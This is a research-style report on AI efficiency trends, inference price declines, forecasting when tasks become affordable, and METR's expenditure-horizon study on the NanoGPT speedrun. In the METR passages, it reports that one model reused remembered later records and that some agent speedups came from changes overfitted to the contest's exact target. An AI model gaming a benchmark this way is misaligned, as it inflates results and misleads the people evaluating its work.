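| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, compared with LSTMs | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025, if the gains multiply | 1.9 times |
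| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times |

In February 2026, Ho's own best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This includes improvements made after the initial training.

### What forecasts do with effective compute

Many forecasts project effective compute and then estimate what AI could do with it. GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, simulates how investment raises effective compute and how that lets AI take over more of the economy's tasks. Changing the assumed rate of efficiency gains can move a forecast by years. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model originally gave a median date of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence. According to Epoch AI, that may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

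Gundlach and colleagues cite GATE as a forecast that assumes smooth exponential efficiency gains whatever the level of compute. Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. If physical compute then stops growing for three years, a forecast that treats efficiency as independent still predicts 27-fold growth in effective compute. But if all the efficiency gains came from using Transformers at ever larger scale, they would stop too, and effective compute would not grow at all. Actual growth would probably fall between these two figures, since better data and some inventions help at any scale.

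If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the two forecasts could match. They diverge when chips or electricity run short, or when a government limits training runs. They also differ on the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own methods so quickly that progress accelerates without much more hardware. Josephson adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Ho thinks faster software progress makes such an explosion more likely and scale dependence makes it less likely. On balance, Ho came to consider it less likely than before. Automated researchers might still find inventions that need little compute, or make better data.

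### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reports the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss is the loss after the initial training on text and before any later training. All 13 models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Pachocki proposes that developers use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

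Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times faster. The later rate is based on less than a year of releases.

Under the scaling law that Ho and colleagues used, steady growth in effective compute produces smaller and smaller drops in loss. The acceleration therefore suggests that OpenAI's effective compute, at least for predicting code, has grown much faster in 2026 than before. It doesn't show how much of this growth came from bigger training runs, better methods or better code in the training data. Separating these would require knowing at least how much compute each model took to train, and ideally how the old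 methods would have performed with the same amount.

The drop may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If gw is right, part of the drop is a one-time catch-up, and extending the new trend line into 2027 would overestimate progress. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

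Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own falling loss curve in reply to Pachocki, and noted that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

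In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). It isn't clear whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a cap on pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

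## The price of using a system, and forecasts of when it is affordable

Customers pay for inference rather than training. Price-performance relates the price they pay to the results they get. Researchers can track it by fixing a benchmark score and following the price of reaching it, or by fixing a budget and following the best score achievable within it.

### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, did both for the period from April 2024 to November 2025. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science questions), mock papers for the American mathematics competition AIME, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). They took Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on these benchmarks and multiplied them by the lowest token prices available at the time. They found those prices in the Internet Archive's copies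 of Artificial Analysis' website.

They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + ε

The price is what it costs to run the whole benchmark, t is time in years and ε is the error. Logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The important number is β₂, the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of 5.3 a year.

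Their main estimates use only models on the Pareto frontier, which here means models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The table gives the factor by which prices fell per year, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Frontier models | All models | Open-weight frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
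| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) | too few models |

A factor below 1 means that prices rose, so the SWE-bench data, which include only 13 frontier points, are compatible with no fall at all. Rates of decline also varied widely around the averages. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest score band but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest.

Prices can fall because of better methods, cheaper hardware or thinner profit margins. To isolate the methods, Gundlach and colleagues turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep the margins thin. They divided the price falls for these models by 1.43 to allow for cheaper hardware, which left a factor of about 3 a year for algorithms. (The 1.43 assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. The title of their source, an Epoch AI analysis, gives a 30% yearly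 rise in performance per dollar, which would make the divisor 1.3 and the result about 3.5.)

"Algorithms" here also covers better training data and distillation. The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. With all open-weight models instead of just the frontier ones, the GPQA-Diamond figure is 0.85, which would mean that methods got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues think models off the frontier may be built for other goals, such as speed. That's plausible, but if so, the factor of 3 is an estimate for buyers who pick the best-value model each time.

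### What a fixed budget buys

Over the same period, the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of roughly 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. Both trends are possible because record scores take so much more computation. If the price of a unit of inference falls tenfold but the next small gain needs 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, the original version of ARC Prize's puzzles.

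To find out how much of the progress in scores came with higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues reversed the regression to predict scores instead of prices. Among frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, logit(score) rose by 1.30 a year, or by 0.68 with the price of the run held fixed. This means the odds of a correct answer grew 3.7-fold a year, but only about twofold at a constant price. Controlling for price made less difference on AIME (2.6 to 2.2) and SWE-bench Verified (1.10 to 0.89), perhaps because reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of inference.

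The halving on GPQA-Diamond depends on which models are in the sample. For the seven models that set a new record, the trend is 1.00 with or without the adjustment. But the newer record-setters were also more expensive, and a regression on seven data points can hardly separate the effect of price from that of time.

Benchmarks show a similar contrast when the budget is capped. The best score available under a fixed price has levelled off on GPQA-Diamond, but on AIME a ten-cent model at one point matched the score a one-dollar model had achieved three months earlier.

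### Why other estimates are higher

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the benchmark. It estimated a factor of 40 a year for matching GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens, and by December 2024 the small model Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12.

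These are prices per token, and a reasoning model can cost less per token but more per answer because it writes many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. They also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data started a year later. According to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI's data ran from April 2023 to March 2025, and prices may fall unusually fast when a market is new. Epoch AI cautioned that the steepest falls were recent and might not last.

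But token counts can't be the whole explanation. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* uses the cost per task and still finds a decline equivalent to 64-fold a year. In its example, achieving a certain score on a set of odd machine-learning problems cost about $0.60 with GPT-4 from June 2023 and later $0.0014 with Llama 3.3 70B. The early starting date or the choice of benchmark probably matters as well.

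Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked token prices within tiers of the market and found that they fell much more slowly. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, which means they fell by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year, respectively. A customer who stays in one tier sees list prices fall at roughly these rates, and may also get a better model each year.

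### A comparison from November 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compares two Meta models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Muse Ember scores 36 at $0.14 per task and Muse Wonder scores 44 at $6.95, so Ember costs about a fiftieth as much for eight fewer points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also scores 36, at $0.41 per task. At the top of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists 65 points at $26.54 per task, about 190 times Ember's price.

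Whether the eight points are worth paying for depends on the job. On a benchmark of workplace automation, the two Meta models tie at 68.1%. On a test of factual knowledge, Ember gets only 21.1% right, mostly because it declines to answer 64% of the questions.

Token prices alone would have given a poor idea of these costs. Ember and Haiku 5.5 cost the same per token for ordinary input and output, but Ember uses about a third as many output tokens, and its cached input (text the provider has already processed) costs 60% less. Cached input makes up most of the cost when Artificial Analysis tests models as agents. Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for it, so they left it out for GPQA-Diamond and used current prices for SWE-bench Verified. The price record is therefore weakest for agents, which are now a large part of what people want to forecast.

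A price cut doesn't always make a task cheaper. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, although Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic also lowered its main token prices for Fable 5.2, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens.

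### When a task becomes affordable

Forecasts of automation often don't state a price. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a forecaster means automation "at a reasonable cost" or at any cost, and that the estimated probability might change completely between the two. For example, a forecast that an AI system will do a task by 2028 could come true through a single run that is too expensive to be worth repeating.

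With a price trend, a forecaster can turn the first date into the second. If a task first costs P, a person charges H, and the price falls by a factor of f each year, the system matches the person's price after

t = ln(P/H) / ln(f) years.

OpenAI spent $3,000 per ARC-AGI task. If a person would do a comparable job for $100 (an invented figure), the price would have to fall 30-fold to match. That would take about 1.5 years if prices fall tenfold a year and 2.1 years if they fall fivefold. The time ranges from one year to 6.4 years using the rates for the highest and lowest bands of GPQA-Diamond scores, so the choice of trend matters more than the exact wage.

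The delay may also get longer if record-setting models keep getting more expensive, because later abilities will start at a higher price. Each tenfold rise in the starting price adds 1 to 1.4 years at the same two rates.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued that a shift from bigger training runs to more inference creates a lasting economic burden, because a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users but has to pay for inference each time. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so the burden might not last. The price data support Epoch AI for a fixed task, but users who always want the newest capability may keep paying more, as they did between 2024 and 2025.

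Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that powerful capabilities could be misused as they become cheap, and the same arithmetic applies to that risk. If a cyberattack costs $100,000 in computing today and the cost follows the trend of falling fivefold to tenfold a year, it will cost $1,000 in two to three years. A risk assessment that records only whether a model can carry out the attack would not show this change.

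### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an AI agent's "expenditure horizon" on an optimisation problem, which is the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The measure assumes that agents make the easy gains cheaply but level off sooner than people do, so the agent is better value below that budget and the human is better value above it.

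METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. Together, these took about 142 hours and improved the time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then scaled the estimates up to match the interviews. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

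For the agents, METR started six models from record 78, set in March 2026, and gave each up to $10,000 for model use and GPU time over five days. It chose a late record because in earlier trials, which started from a 2024 record, at least one model openly reused improvements it remembered from later records.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up on re-testing, so their horizon is $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5, with a horizon of $2,300 and a speedup of about 1%. For comparison, METR estimates that all the human work on the contest took about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. It concludes that agents working alone have had little effect so far on progress in NanoGPT.

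Those dollar figures depend strongly on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the order of the two models reverses in the cheapest case. The true human cost is probably above $2,500, because METR left out a further 500 hours or so that one contestant spent over the year thinking and talking about the contest. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that he and the other contestant reported. METR also left out GPU spending, but that was only $3,000 to $4,000 per person across all their records.

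Other limitations could make the horizon too high or too low. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks its setup encouraged wasteful ones, although making them cheaper wouldn't raise the maximum speedup much. A developer might have trained its model on this contest, which would inflate the agent's results. The measure covers only agents working alone, although a person working with an agent might outperform either alone. It also stops making sense once agents no longer level off before people do, because the two curves then never cross. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these runs, so the dollar figures are already dated.

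### Counting human effort

The framework lists human intervention as a resource, but METR's attempt to measure it shows how hard it is to estimate effort from the finished work. One contestant spent 40 hours reading and experimenting to make a fairly small change to the code, which the language model estimated would take about 7 hours. Contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed and left no trace in the result.

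METR estimates that original ideas took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as ideas borrowed from existing work. Someone who borrows an idea only has to adapt it, because others have already done the original research.

Few AI results come with even a rough account of the human input. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gives one for an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. One researcher worked with the model, which took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. These figures let a reader weigh the result against its cost, though the researcher may not have worked the same number of hours as the model.

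People also have to check what a system produces. METR did more than 40 re-runs of every solution claimed as progress, and asked the contest's maintainer which changes he would accept. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some changes because they were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. The agents' costs cover only model use and GPU time, not this human checking.

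The cost of checking results can change a forecast considerably. In the $3,000 example, if reviewing each result takes $50 worth of someone's time, the system has to cost $50 instead of $100 to compete, which takes 1.8 to 2.5 years. If the review costs $100, no fall in the price of computing is enough, and the forecast depends on whether people can check less or check faster.

### Whether evaluators publish costs

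Gundlach and colleagues called on evaluators to publish the price of each test and the resources it used. They complained that private firms such as Artificial Analysis kept benchmark costs and past prices hidden or hard to find. Testing had also become expensive. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models cost thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a university group comparing a dozen.

Some evaluators now publish more than a cost per task. For Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis also reports the time per task (44.1 minutes) and the output tokens for the whole index (275 million), and METR plotted its agents' gains against their spending. These figures still leave out the human time spent on setup and checking.

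Prices are still hard to track over several years because the tests keep changing. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Intelligence Index in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, but the newer model wasn't worse. Between the two scores, Artificial Analysis had dropped three of the index's benchmarks, added two and upgraded three others. On the day it made those changes, it also launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability on one continuous scale. If such a scale were published alongside prices, researchers could compare what a given level of capability cost in different years without searching the Internet Archive.
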